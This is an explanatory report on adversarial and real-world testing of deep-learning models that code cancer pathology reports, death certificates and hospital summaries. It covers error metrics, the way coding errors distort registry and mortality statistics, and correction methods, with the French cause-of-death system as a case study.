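# Adversarial testing of deep-learning models that code clinical records

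## How models assign codes to clinical records

Clinical coding translates medical records, mostly free text from doctors and laboratories, into entries from a standard list. The main list is the International Classification of Diseases, whose tenth revision, ICD-10, covers diseases and causes of death. Cancer registries, which count every new cancer in a population, also use ICD-O-3, a companion list for the site and cell type of tumours. Scottish hospital codes feed a national data set for planning and epidemiology, while American hospitals code mainly to bill, as *Automated clinical coding* notes. Coding is slow, with certified coders in Taiwan needing 22 minutes for an average inpatient record, according to *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*.

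Deep-learning models now do some of the coding of clinical records. Developers train these classifiers on records that people have already coded, adjusting each model's internal numbers (often millions of them) until its codes mostly match theirs. A model can score well on ordinary records and still assign wrong codes when somebody changes a few words that would make no difference to a human coder. Adversarial testing means making such changes on purpose and counting the failures.

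### One report, from laboratory to registry

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory electronically sends a two-page biopsy report to the state's cancer registry. The report contains the patient's details and history, a description of the tissue as seen with the naked eye and under the microscope, and a diagnosis, "infiltrating duct carcinoma, left breast, upper outer quadrant".

The registry must first determine whether the report is reportable, meaning that it describes a condition the registry is required by law or rule to record. American registries may hold information only on cancer cases, but the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) notes that they receive large numbers of irrelevant reports. This report qualifies, so it goes on to coding.

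Software then splits the text into tokens, which here are words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) included only words that occurred at least five times in their training reports from Kentucky, which left 117,751 words. They also set a cut-off at 3,000 words per report. A rare misspelling therefore has no number of its own, and a diagnosis near the end of a very long report may never reach the model.

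Different networks process the numbers in different ways. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* (De Angeli, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a network built for cancer registries. It turns each word into a list of 300 numbers and slides filters over every run of three, four and five words. It keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the report, so a phrase as short as "infiltrating duct carcinoma" can determine the code even in a long report. The last layers convert these responses into a score for every code on the list. For the invented report, the scores for tumour site might be 0.98 for breast, 0.01 for skin and close to zero for each of the other 68 sites.

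The scores add up to one and look like probabilities, but networks trained in the usual way tend to give their predictions scores that are too high. Developers therefore choose a threshold by experiment. De Angeli and colleagues tested thresholds in steps of 0.001 on reports with known codes and chose the lowest one above which at least 97% of predictions were correct, the accuracy their partner registries require. Below the threshold, the model abstains and a person codes the report.

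NCI (2023) described the remaining steps in workshop slides for registry staff. The software checks confidence flags for four fields: site, laterality (left or right), histology (cell type) and behaviour (roughly, benign or malignant). If all four flags pass, the registry's database stores C50.4 for the upper outer quadrant of the breast, the code for the left side, 8500 for duct carcinoma and 3 for malignant, and nobody has to read the report. If any flag fails, the report joins a queue for a registrar, the registry's human coder, who can still use the model's two best guesses. The workflow also includes a 10% selection for quality control. Finally, the software links the report to a tumour already on file or opens a possible new case. By NCI's count, a finished case draws on an average of about 3.6 records, so another document may reveal a wrong code on this report.

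### Yes or no, one code, many codes

Finding reportable cases is a yes-or-no task, and its particular danger is that a "no" removes the record from view. Hands and colleagues write that an outside company's filter screened Kentucky's pathology reports until November 2023, and the reports the filter rejected never reached the registry.

Coding a tumour's site or histology means choosing one code from a list by scoring all the codes against each other. The lists are long, and some codes are much more common than others. In the data that De Angeli and colleagues used, histology had 639 possible codes; the two most common covered 41% of reports, and 127 had fewer than ten examples each. Some codes for the exact part of an organ are also so similar that trained people confuse them, such as "mouth, not specified" and an overlapping lesion of unspecified parts of the mouth.

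For mortality statistics, each death certificate needs a single code for the underlying cause of death. The ICD, as quoted in *A Deep Artificial Neural Network−Based Model for Prediction of Underlying Cause*, defines this as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death", so a model must work out the order of events as well as recognise disease names. *Combining a deep-learning-based approach, rule-based automated expert system and targeted manual coding* (Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the French system. A certificate for a 55-year-old woman lists cardiorespiratory arrest on the first line, then pleural effusion, lung metastases and breast cancer. The model, which works like a translation program, writes an ICD-10 code for each line and then gives the underlying cause as C50.9, breast cancer, from the fourth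 line. *Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea* (Lee and Im, 2025) studied the same task on 693,587 Korean certificates.

A hospital discharge summary needs many codes. The usual model for this task makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every code on the list. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), for example, uses a public American collection of 122,304 summaries with 16,155 different codes. The codes also have to fit together. American guidelines call for several distinct but consistent codes when a patient has an injury, as *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) explains. The order of the codes matters because the main diagnosis has the most influence on which payment group the stay falls into. An altered summary can therefore keep nearly all its correct codes and still produce a different bill.

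### Local practice and the division of labour

A model that works in one place may be given quite different text in another. Countries adapt ICD-10 to their own needs, and European cancer registries variously use ICD-9, ICD-10 and ICD-O, according to *Automated data collection in cancer care*. American and British hospitals employ trained coders, whereas in Scandinavia junior doctors commonly code the records, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*. In some Chinese hospitals clinicians enter the codes and coders audit them, while in others coders work from the clinicians' free text, including abbreviations (*Construction of a semi-automatic ICD-10 coding system*). Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration* that some cancer registries still collect cases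 on paper forms and that nearly 40 countries have no population-based registry.

A tester has to know how the text is changed before it reaches the model. In France, 58% of death certificates for 2023 were still on paper. According to *Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023* (Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues, 2025), a contractor types these up, correcting spelling and dropping articles, and does the same for electronic certificates that the first round of automatic coding rejects. A doctor's misspelling may therefore disappear before the text reaches the neural network, and a test that feeds misspellings straight into the network would overstate the risk.

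A model can also use text that human coders ignore. At the NCI workshop, a registry employee asked why the coding software uses the clinical history, which the manuals apparently tell human coders to leave out. The answer was that developers had trained the model on all the text fields. An edit to a passage that a registrar would skip can therefore change the code.

Some models replace human coders for part of the workload. NCI's automatic coding service, run with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was working in 19 registries in 2024 and coded about a quarter of their pathology reports without human help. In France, a rule-based program first tries to code every death certificate. It coded 62% of 2023 deaths, a deep-learning model coded 21% and people coded 15%; no certificate arrived for the remaining 2%. The Kentucky Cancer Registry uses OncoID, a classifier that separates reportable from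 non-reportable pathology reports, and Hands and colleagues have retrained it on local records.

Elsewhere the model suggests codes that a person accepts or corrects, or it selects records for people to code. The French office uses its model's confidence scores to choose which certificates go to its human coders. Models could also check codes that people have already assigned. Hospitals routinely audit their coding, but Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, found little research on using models for this. These arrangements matter for testing because a person has a chance to catch a wrong suggestion, while a wrong automatic code usually goes unreviewed.

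### Counting the errors

Suppose a model assigns one site code to each of 1,000 pathology reports, and only three sites occur in them. The counts below are invented.

| Site | True cases | Found | Missed | Wrongly assigned | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 600 | 588 | 12 | 12 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.98 |
| Lung | 390 | 382 | 8 | 17 | 97.9% | 95.7% | 0.97 |
| Gum | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10.0% | 100% | 0.18 |

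Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model finds: 382 of 390 for lung. The false-negative rate is the rest, 8 of 390, or 2.1%. Precision is the share of the model's "lung" labels that are right, 382 of 399. The false-positive rate has a different denominator, the reports that are not lung cancer, and comes to 17 of 610, or 2.8%. (Specificity is one minus that.)

When cases are rare, a model can have a modest false-positive rate but low precision. If only 10 reports in 1,000 are reportable, a false-positive rate of 10% gives the registrars 99 false alarms for at most 10 real cases.

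F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. With many codes, there are two ways to calculate an overall F1. Micro F1 pools the counts for all the codes first. Here, 971 reports are right and 29 are wrong, which gives 0.971. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each code, here 0.71. Micro F1 is high even though the model missed nine of the ten gum cancers, and missing the tenth would have lowered it only to 0.970.

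Real systems show the same gap. In 2024, NCI reported that its service was over 98% accurate on the reports it coded automatically, and that the underlying model's macro F1 for histology was 0.33. Both figures can be true because the first covers only the reports on which the model was confident, while the second weights every histology equally, however rare. *Code Like Humans* (2025) cites evidence that F1 for a code rises with the number of training examples and levels off at around 100 examples, which many codes never reach.

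The choice of test records can hide the problem just as well. Many studies of hospital coding test only the 50 most common codes. In a widely used set of American hospital records, Gan and colleagues found that those 50 make up 34% of all the codes assigned, and that no hospital stay had all its codes among them. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* addresses this by grouping summaries into three bands by how rare their rarest code was in training, drawing 50 from each band, and scoring common and rare codes separately.

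An F1 score alone is also not enough to choose a model. Hands and colleagues chose a version that missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms over the one with the best F1. All these measures count any departure from the human code as an error. Across 32 British studies, the median accuracy of human coders was 83%, with a range from 50% to 98%, so some of a model's apparent errors will be mistakes by the human coders.

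### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately changed to make the model err, even though the correct label stays the same. For example, if someone rewrites "infiltrating duct carcinoma" in a report as "infiltrating ductal ca." and the model now marks the report non-reportable, the rewritten report is an adversarial example.

The definition depends on the idea of a *label-preserving change*, an edit after which a competent human coder would still assign the same code. Changing "3 cm" to "30 mm" preserves every label in the invented breast report. Deleting "no" from "no evidence of malignancy" does not, so a model should change its answer. Some edits preserve one label but not another. Changing "right" to "left", for example, doesn't affect the tumour's site code but makes its laterality code wrong. A tester has to decide which edits preserve the labels for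 each task separately, preferably with a registrar's help.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows. A *white-box attack* uses the model's internal parameters. For example, a contractor with a copy of the registry's model could calculate which word adds most to the score for breast cancer and change that word. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has only the model's outputs or a general knowledge of the task. For example, a billing clerk could submit several wordings of one discharge summary and keep the one that earns the most.

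*Worst-case recall* is the share of true cases a model still finds after the strongest attack tried within a stated limit on edits. Suppose a model finds 98 of 100 breast cancers in the original reports. A tester then tries many label-preserving edits on each report, changing at most three words, and the model still finds 81 of the cancers under every edit tried. Recall is 98% and worst-case recall is 81%. The *attack success rate* is the share of initially correct predictions that an attack makes wrong, here 17 of 98, or about 17%. Worst-case recall depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for edits, so a more thorough search under the same three-word limit might lower it further.

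## Which coding errors harm patients or distort disease statistics

The harm from a wrong code depends on how the code is used. Testers should therefore rank possible errors by harm before choosing test records. Otherwise the test will mostly measure common errors, many of which are mild.

A coding error harms a patient directly when the code triggers an action. A registry might use its codes to arrange follow-up, find candidates for a clinical trial or alert a specialist team. A patient with the wrong code would then be overlooked or contacted by mistake. Coding errors can also harm patients indirectly by distorting statistics. *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* notes that cancer registries supply the data for surveillance, research and quality monitoring. Coudin and Robert (2024), in *Les statistiques sur les causes de décès*, describe how epidemiologists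 use causes of death to rank public health problems and compare regions and social groups. A wrong trend can misdirect money or a screening programme, though it is rarely possible to identify the patients harmed.

| Error | Possible effect on a patient | Statistic it distorts | How it might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer report marked non-reportable | No follow-up, trial match or alert | Incidence too low | Another record of the same tumour, or a death certificate that names cancer |
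| Wrong site or cell type | Match to the wrong trial or team | One cancer's count too high, another's too low | A second report that disagrees, or an implausible pair of codes |
| Malignant tumour coded as benign | Same as for a missed cancer | Incidence too low | Cancer treatment for a "benign" tumour |
| Missed metastasis | No referral for advanced disease | Survival by stage | A later scan or treatment record |
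| Wrong underlying cause of death | Missed warning to others, for example about an infection | Mortality by cause | A clash with age or sex, or a break in a trend |
| False or missing comorbidity (a second illness) | Wrong alert, or none | Risk-adjusted death rates, research cohorts | An audit, or a drug with no matching diagnosis |

### Following each error to its effect

For most registries, a missed reportable cancer ranks near the top of harmful coding errors because staff no longer see the report. Other documents about the same tumour may still lead the registry to the case, but not if the patient has only one report, as with a small melanoma that a clinic removes completely, or if the model misclassifies the same wording every time. Missed reports are also hard to detect in a hospital registry. *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding* (Toh, Kongkamol and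 colleagues, 2026) points out that referral patterns often leave such registries incomplete anyway, so a missed report can look like a patient who went elsewhere.

A wrong site code moves a case from one count to another and leaves the cancer total unchanged. Confusing two quadrants of the breast affects few published figures, but coding a breast cancer as lung cancer makes the breast count too low and the lung count too high. Human coders make both kinds of mistake. Jahani, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2023), in *Qualitative analysis of the coding of pathological data of cancer registry centers*, compared codes from pathology centres in northern Iran with those of a registry expert. Where the centres had supplied a site code, it matched the expert's organ group 93% of the time but the expert's exact code only 62% of the time. Most of the disagreements would therefore not affect a national table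 that lists cancers by organ.

Errors in behaviour codes are worse, because coding a malignant tumour as benign removes it from the cancer count. In the same study, the expert classed 1,700 of 1,765 tumours as malignant, while the centres' data showed 605 malignant and 1,150 benign. Exactly 1,150 reports had arrived without site, cell-type or behaviour codes, so the blanks seem to have been counted as benign. The centres' malignant count was therefore only about a third of the expert's. A coding model with a default value for empty fields could make the same error, and a tester can check for it with a few blank records.

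The opposite error, coding an early non-invasive growth as invasive cancer, raises reported incidence and makes survival look better, since few people die of such growths.

When a model misses metastases, it counts those patients as having localised cancer, which lowers that group's recorded survival. Suppose 90 of 100 patients with localised cancer and 30 of 100 with metastases survive for five years. If the model misses the metastases of 20 typical patients, six of whom survive, recorded survival for localised cancer drops from 90% to 80% (96 of 120), although nobody's treatment has changed. The wording of scan reports makes this error likely. Jo, Park and Sim (2026), in *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis*, describe these reports as full of negations, hedges and expressions of doubt.

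A wrong underlying cause of death cannot harm the person who died, but it may harm others if it hides a case of tuberculosis or one of a series of poisonings. Such errors are usually discovered late. CépiDc, the French office that codes causes of death, coded the 2023 deaths from June 2024 to March 2025, and the results went to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, in June 2025. It planned to finish coding the 2024 deaths at the end of February 2026 (CépiDc, 2026).

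Comorbidity codes matter mainly because they are used in risk adjustment, which compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected for patients as ill as its own. In a hypothetical hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have heart failure and a 12% risk of dying, and the rest have a 4% risk. The expected number of deaths is 56, so the hospital is average if 56 patients die. If the model misses heart failure in 50 patients, the expected number falls to 52 and the hospital appears to have 8% more deaths than expected. A false comorbidity makes a hospital look better than it is and can also raise its payment.

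### Putting the errors in order

For each type of error, a tester can estimate how many will occur in a year, how many a later step will catch, and what effect the rest will have. Suppose a registry expects 300 missed cancer reports, 600 wrong breast quadrants and 20 malignant tumours coded as benign. Other documents reveal 240 of the missed cancers, which leaves 60 lost cases. No later step catches the 20 miscoded tumours or the 600 wrong quadrants. The quadrant errors rank last, although they are the most common, because nobody uses the quadrant data in this registry.

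The ranking of errors would change in a registry that matches patients to trials by cell type, because a wrong histology code would then affect which trials a patient is matched to without a human checking it. Errors that trigger an automatic action should generally rank above errors that only affect a statistical table, unless the table is small and closely watched, like the one for maternal deaths.

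CépiDc already ranks errors in this way. When its rule-based program cannot code a death, CépiDc sends it to experts if it belongs to a group it calls sensitive, which covers any mention of HIV or AIDS, maternal deaths and certain deaths of children under 15. For 2023, Boulet and colleagues count 2,890 of these, including 77 maternal deaths. Human coders also handled all 182 certificates on which the neural network had detected tuberculosis but the final underlying cause was something else. A similar rule for drug dependence added 210. Both rules help find cases that may have been wrongly left out of a rare category, which checking only the records already in that category would miss.

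### How errors change a count

Let p be the true share of cases among the records, Se the model's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The records that the model labels as cases come from two groups. True cases make up a share p of all records, and the model finds Se of them. Non-cases make up 1 − p, and the model wrongly labels 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives

observed prevalence = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

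If a model with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.99 codes 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are true cases, it finds 970 of those cases and wrongly flags 990 of the other 99,000 records. The registry then counts 1,960 cases, almost double the true number, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity both look excellent.

If Se and Sp are known, the equation can be solved for p:

p = (observed prevalence + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

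This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. In the example it gives (0.0196 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0096 / 0.96 = 0.01, so the corrected count is 1,000, the true number.

Suppose sensitivity falls to 0.87 because a large laboratory changes its report template, and nobody notices. The model finds 870 cases and still raises 990 false alarms, so the registry records 1,860. Its statisticians still use 0.97 in the correction and get 0.0086 / 0.96, or about 896 cases. The disease appears to have declined by a tenth, although nothing has changed in the population. The raw count fell by only 5%, so the correction exaggerates the false decline. With the true sensitivity of 0.87, the formula would have returned 1,000.

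For a rare disease, a small change in specificity has an even larger effect. If sensitivity stays at 0.97 but specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.985, the registry records 2,455 cases. Correcting that count with the old specificity gives about 1,516, which would wrongly suggest an epidemic.

Epidemiologists know about this weakness. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, describes the estimator as unbiased in large samples if the test's characteristics stay constant. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* adds that the accuracy estimates must be unbiased for the specific application. Figures from a developer's test set may not meet that condition in another registry. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, suspect that the lack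 of suitable accuracy figures is the largest barrier to using the method. If the model labels fewer than 1% of records as cases, assuming a specificity of 0.99 makes the corrected count negative. This impossible result is a warning sign that the assumed specificity is probably wrong for those records.

The correction also carries over the uncertainty in Se and Sp. Edwards and colleagues give the variance as the sum of three terms, all divided by (Se + Sp − 1)²:

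- observed prevalence × (1 − observed prevalence) / n, where n is the number of records in the main data;
- Se × (1 − Se) × p² / m, where m is the number of true cases in the validation data;
- Sp × (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)² / r, where r is the number of non-cases there.

If the registry in the example had estimated its model's accuracy from 200 true cases and 2,000 non-cases, the standard error would be about 234 cases, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 540 to 1,460. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the third term, so checking more non-cases would reduce it far more than checking more true cases.

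Edwards and colleagues report a real example of the same problem. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points because the validation data included only 32 women without HIV.

### Why concentrated errors do not average out

Some errors cancel out in the totals. If a model codes 50 lung cancers as breast cancer and 50 breast cancers as lung cancer, both totals are still right. Zambetta and colleagues found something close to this for skin diseases on French death certificates. The model often failed to identify them correctly, but the wrongly added cases and the missed cases offset each other in the count.

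Coding errors cancel out in a category's total only if as many records enter the category by mistake as leave it. In the worked example, 30 cases leave and 990 enter. With ten times as many records, 300 would leave and 9,900 would enter. A larger data set reduces random variation but not consistent bias, so the confidence interval narrows around a biased estimate.

An average can also hide where the errors are. The fall in sensitivity from 0.97 to 0.87 could mean that every hospital lost about a tenth of its cases, or that one hospital in ten lost all of them. Suppose ten hospitals each have 10,000 records and 100 cases, and the model finds 97 cases at each of nine hospitals but none at the tenth, whose reports use a different layout. It then finds 873 of the 1,000 cases. A correction based on the average sensitivity restores the total to 1,000, but it assigns about 111 cases to each of the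 nine hospitals and none to the tenth. A map would then show one district with no disease, surrounded by districts with slightly inflated rates.

Edwards and colleagues' solution is to correct each group separately, using that group's own sensitivity and specificity. To do this, a registry would need checked records from every large hospital and false-negative rates for each cancer site, like those Hands and colleagues calculated for Kentucky.

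Missing death certificates also tend to be concentrated in certain groups. CépiDc received no certificate for 12,850 of the deaths in 2023 and coded them as having an unknown cause. Men accounted for 54.3% of these deaths, compared with 49.8% of all deaths, and the people who died were generally younger. If the certificates had been missing at random, the count for every cause would have fallen by the same 2%.

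### Correcting a count with a hand-coded sample

A registry that doubts its accuracy figures can draw a random sample of its current records, have people code them, and use the difference between the human and model codes to correct the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this idea, with confidence intervals that hold without any assumptions about the model. For a count, the estimate is

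corrected count = model's count in all records + (human count − model's count in the sample) × (all records / sampled records)

In the example, after the unnoticed fall in sensitivity, the model labels 1,860 of 100,000 records as cases. Human coders check a random sample of 5,000 records and find 50 true cases. The model labelled 43 of these as cases, along with 50 records that were not cases, so its count for the sample is 93. It therefore overcounts by 43 in the sample, which scales up by 20 to 860 in the full set. Subtracting 860 from 1,860 gives a corrected estimate of 1,000 cases, and this method works without knowing that sensitivity has changed.

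This estimate has a standard error of about 150 cases. Multiplying the 50 human-coded cases by 20 would have given a standard error of about 140. The model's codes did not make the estimate more precise, because the model raises more false alarms than it finds cases. A tuned version of the method, called PPI++ in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), can give the model's codes less than full weight. Here the best weight is a little under a half, which reduces the standard error to about 110. The paper also provides formulas for the number of human-coded records a study needs, and warns that treating predictions as human codes makes that number too small.

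The method requires a random sample of records from the same stream that the registry is counting, or at least a known chance of selection for each record. A sample of low-confidence records would exaggerate the model's errors. The human codes must also be right, because the method corrects the model's count towards the human one, including any mistakes. Finally, the model must not have learned from the sampled records. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if the model has, its errors will look too small and the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

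The last condition is a problem for registries that also want to train models on their human-coded records. Zrnic and Candès (2023) address this in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. The registry divides the human-coded records into parts, trains a model on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. They found this consistently more powerful than setting aside a fixed fraction of the records for training.

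A random sample of 5,000 would correct the total but not the count for each hospital. In the ten-hospital example, it would include only about five true cases from the hospital with the unusual layout. If the model missed all five, that might raise suspicion, but five cases are far too few to estimate that hospital's count reliably.

### The French cause-of-death system

The most detailed evaluation in this report of how a coding model changes national statistics comes from France. The country's rule-based program, Iris/Muse, looks up each phrase on a death certificate in a dictionary and then applies the international rules for choosing the underlying cause of death. Most of the certificates it rejects contain a phrase missing from the dictionary.

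The neural network that translates the rejected certificates into codes has 142 million parameters and was trained on 5.9 million coded certificates. Its inputs are the text, the person's sex and age group, the year, the type of form and the apparent circumstances of death. A second network selects the underlying cause from four candidates: the first network's three most likely predictions and the cause that Iris/Muse derives from the first network's codes.

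People coded roughly 95,000 certificates for 2023. About 47,000 were drawn at random, 41,000 were those on which the network seemed least reliable, and the rest were mostly sensitive deaths and corrections. To review the second group, coders started with the lowest confidence scores in each category of the European shortlist, a standard grouping of causes, and worked upwards until the office estimated that 94% of the deaths in every category belonged there. They then raised the target to 95%, 96%, 96.5% and finally 97%. The five rounds covered 34,454 certificates.

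CépiDc evaluates the whole system on certificates that it had already coded using only rules and people, and that it kept out of training. The 2023 evaluation simulated how the new system would have handled 958,679 of these certificates from six years.

| | 2018–2019 deaths | 2023 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Coded by rules | 62% | 62% |
| Coded by neural networks | 34% | 21% |
| Coded by people | 3% | 15% |
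| Agreement with traditional coding, exact ICD-10 code | 93.4% | 96.6% |
| Agreement, European shortlist category | 95.5% | 97.9% |
| Exact agreement on certificates the rules rejected, networks alone | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| The same certificates after hand coding | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The networks alone did no better in the later evaluation. The test certificates were not identical, but nearly all the improvement seems to come from the extra hand coding, which added 2.2 percentage points on the rejected certificates for 2018–2019 and 9.9 points for 2023. Boulet and colleagues calculated that recoding a certificate singled out by the network's scores improved agreement 2.1 times as much as recoding one chosen at random.

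The headline figure of 96.6% includes every rule-coded and hand-coded certificate as correct, because the traditional method would have given it the same code. All the disagreements are therefore among the certificates that only the networks coded. Based on the published counts, the networks' exact code differs from the human one on about 13% of these certificates, and the shortlist category differs on about 8%. If the 13% rate also held for the 133,000 certificates that the networks coded for 2023, roughly 18,000 deaths would have a different code from the one a person would have chosen.

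These disagreements are spread unevenly across diseases. The next table compares the new and traditional systems by ICD-10 chapter in the test population for 2023. The omitted chapters differ by less than 1%.

| Cause of death | Deaths, traditional coding | Precision | Recall | Difference in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 265,884 | 99.4% | 99.5% | +0.1% |
| Circulatory diseases | 218,950 | 98.5% | 98.6% | +0.1% |
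| External causes (accidents, violence, suicide) | 62,980 | 97.9% | 97.3% | −0.6% |
| Mental and behavioural disorders | 40,055 | 97.0% | 98.2% | +1.3% |
| Genitourinary diseases | 17,958 | 97.1% | 96.0% | −1.2% |
| Infectious diseases | 17,445 | 97.8% | 96.4% | −1.4% |
| Musculoskeletal diseases | 6,465 | 96.4% | 93.9% | −2.6% |
| Blood and immune disorders | 4,284 | 91.8% | 89.6% | −2.4% |
| Congenital malformations | 2,489 | 99.2% | 95.5% | −3.8% |
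| Pregnancy and childbirth | 66 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The score for pregnancy is perfect because the policy is to send those deaths to people. For blood disorders, the system misses about 446 deaths and wrongly adds about 343. These errors mostly cancel out, so the total is only 102 too low. But a researcher who used the codes to select people who had died of blood disorders would miss a tenth of them, and 8% of the people selected would have died of something else.

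At the finer level of the shortlist, the new system overestimates deaths from dementia by 2% and underestimates those from kidney disease by 1.7%. It missed the 97% precision target in 11 categories, down from 34 the year before. The worst is a small residual group called "other external causes", which the system undercounts by 6.3%. The undercount was 37% for 2018–2019, and Zambetta and colleagues advised readers not to interpret trends in that category. If both undercounts applied to the published figures, deaths in the category would appear to rise by almost half between 2018–2019 and 2023 even if the true number had not changed. They also considered the apparent rise in the death rate from "other malignant tumours" in 2018 and 2019 impossible to interpret.

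Agreement with traditional coding also doesn't prove that a code is right. CépiDc's staff rechecked about 8,400 certificates for 2023, chosen because they looked inconsistent or concerned important deaths. They changed the underlying cause on 39% of the certificates coded by the rules, 32% of those coded by the networks and 22% of those coded by people. These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary certificates because of how the sample was chosen. One group of 936 certificates is particularly relevant to adversarial testing. Iris/Muse can treat the French word "sur" ("on") as a sign that one condition caused another, and that reading looked doubtful on these certificates. Staff changed the underlying cause on 89% of them.

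Statistics can shift for reasons unrelated to a model's accuracy, which makes real errors harder to recognise. From 2019, France moved all unspecified cardiac arrests from circulatory diseases to unknown causes. Under another French convention, certificates that give the intent as undetermined and mention at most a cardiac arrest now receive the code for an unspecified event of undetermined intent. The number of certificates marked as undetermined and given this code rose from 293 in 2020 to 2,100 in 2023, at least partly because of this convention.

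The French evaluations compare codes with other codes and do not follow patients, so they can measure distortion in the statistics but not whether anyone received worse care. CépiDc has the data to correct its counts by the sampling method, because about 47,000 of the certificates that the rules rejected were randomly selected for human coding. However, it trained its networks on most of at least one of those random samples, so it would have to use the certificates it held back or cross-prediction. The correction would also leave out the 62% of deaths that the rules coded, because the samples included only rejected certificates.

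## How accuracy falls without any attacker

An attack result means little until the tester knows how often the model errs on unaltered records. The model in the earlier example had an attack success rate of about 17% and a worst-case recall of 81%. Suppose a second model finds only 60 of the same 100 breast cancers in the original reports, and the same attack makes it miss six more. Its attack success rate is only 10% because that measure ignores the 40 cancers it missed at the start. Its worst-case recall, which counts those 40, is 54%, much lower than the first model's.

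The starting figure also depends on which records the tester uses. Many of the failures below come from *distribution shift*, a difference between the records a model was trained on and those it is used on. A test on the developer's own records does not include that difference.

### A new hospital or laboratory

A network learns which word patterns go with which codes, and some of those patterns reflect the habits of a single laboratory. Another laboratory may put the diagnosis first, abbreviate differently or replace prose with a checklist. Errors are then concentrated in records from particular senders, as with the tenth hospital in the earlier example.

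*Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* compares two programs on 330 pancreatic cancer reports from Johns Hopkins Hospital. Of these reports, 72% were mostly prose and the rest were partly in a standard template. DeepPhe, a rule-based program, had an error rate of 21.4% on the prose reports and 3.3% on the template reports. A system built on a language model had error rates of 4.6% and 1.1%. These figures appear to be for tumour stage alone. The hospital's pathologists moved towards templates from 2019, so a test on recent reports would understate the errors in a backlog of old ones.

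Some of the drop in accuracy at a new site may come from differences in how records are coded or what they contain, rather than from model errors. In *Toward structuring real-world data* (2023), a model trained on Oregon's registry scored 87.2 out of 100 for histology on Oregon patients, 80.5 in Washington and 78.0 in other states. Much of the drop arose because registrars elsewhere code at a different level of detail. For example, some write "non-small cell lung cancer" where others write "adenocarcinoma", its most common type. *Digital Registrar* (2026) reports a similar effect for a language model that extracts registry data. Accuracy was 92.0% on 893 reports from the developers' hospital and 77.5% on 242 from a public American collection, but the second figure rose to 88.0% once the developers excluded fields that the outside reports did not contain. Before attributing disagreements to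 model error, a tester should have someone who knows the new site's coding habits read a sample of them.

### Revised code lists and reporting rules

Most coding models have a fixed list of possible outputs. If the authorities add a code, the model cannot assign it, so recall for that code is zero until somebody retrains the model. If they retire a code, the model keeps assigning it. These errors start on the day the new list takes effect and affect only the codes that changed, so they are easier to see in a graph of each code's monthly count than in an average across all codes.

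Liu and Nguyen (2026) note in *Bridging the Version Gap* that American authorities revise ICD-10 every year. Larger changes, such as the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10, are harder to handle. According to a figure they cite, only 24.3% of the codes in the American version of ICD-9 have an exact match in ICD-10. Their model represents each code by its official description instead of an index number, so it can learn from ICD-9 and ICD-10 records together.

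A new rule can also change the correct code for a record without changing the list of codes. In 2018, the instructions for recording a tumour's grade became specific to each cancer site. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, therefore scored grade only for diagnoses made before 2018. This keeps the comparison consistent, but their result for grade doesn't apply to the current rules.

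### Rare codes

When a model is trained to reduce its total error, learning a code that appears only five times in the training data helps little. If a record describes a rare disease, the model tends to assign a common code with similar wording. The rare disease then disappears from the coded data, and the common one gains a few incorrect cases that go unnoticed.

In the American hospital data that Liu and Nguyen used, about 18,000 of 26,000 ICD-10 codes appear fewer than ten times, and the usual benchmark leaves those codes out. Their best model had a micro F1 of 58.0% on the 8,000 more frequent codes. On the rare ones, a version trained only on ICD-10 records reached 8.4%. Adding ICD-9 records raised that to 10.7%, which is still too low for the model to be usable on those codes. According to *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026), further training on coded records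 did not fully close the gap between language models and PLM-ICD, an older classifier, on the full list of codes, and recall on rare codes remained especially difficult.

Rare codes are hard to test as well as to learn. If a model finds all ten test cases of a rare cancer, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Wrong labels in the training records

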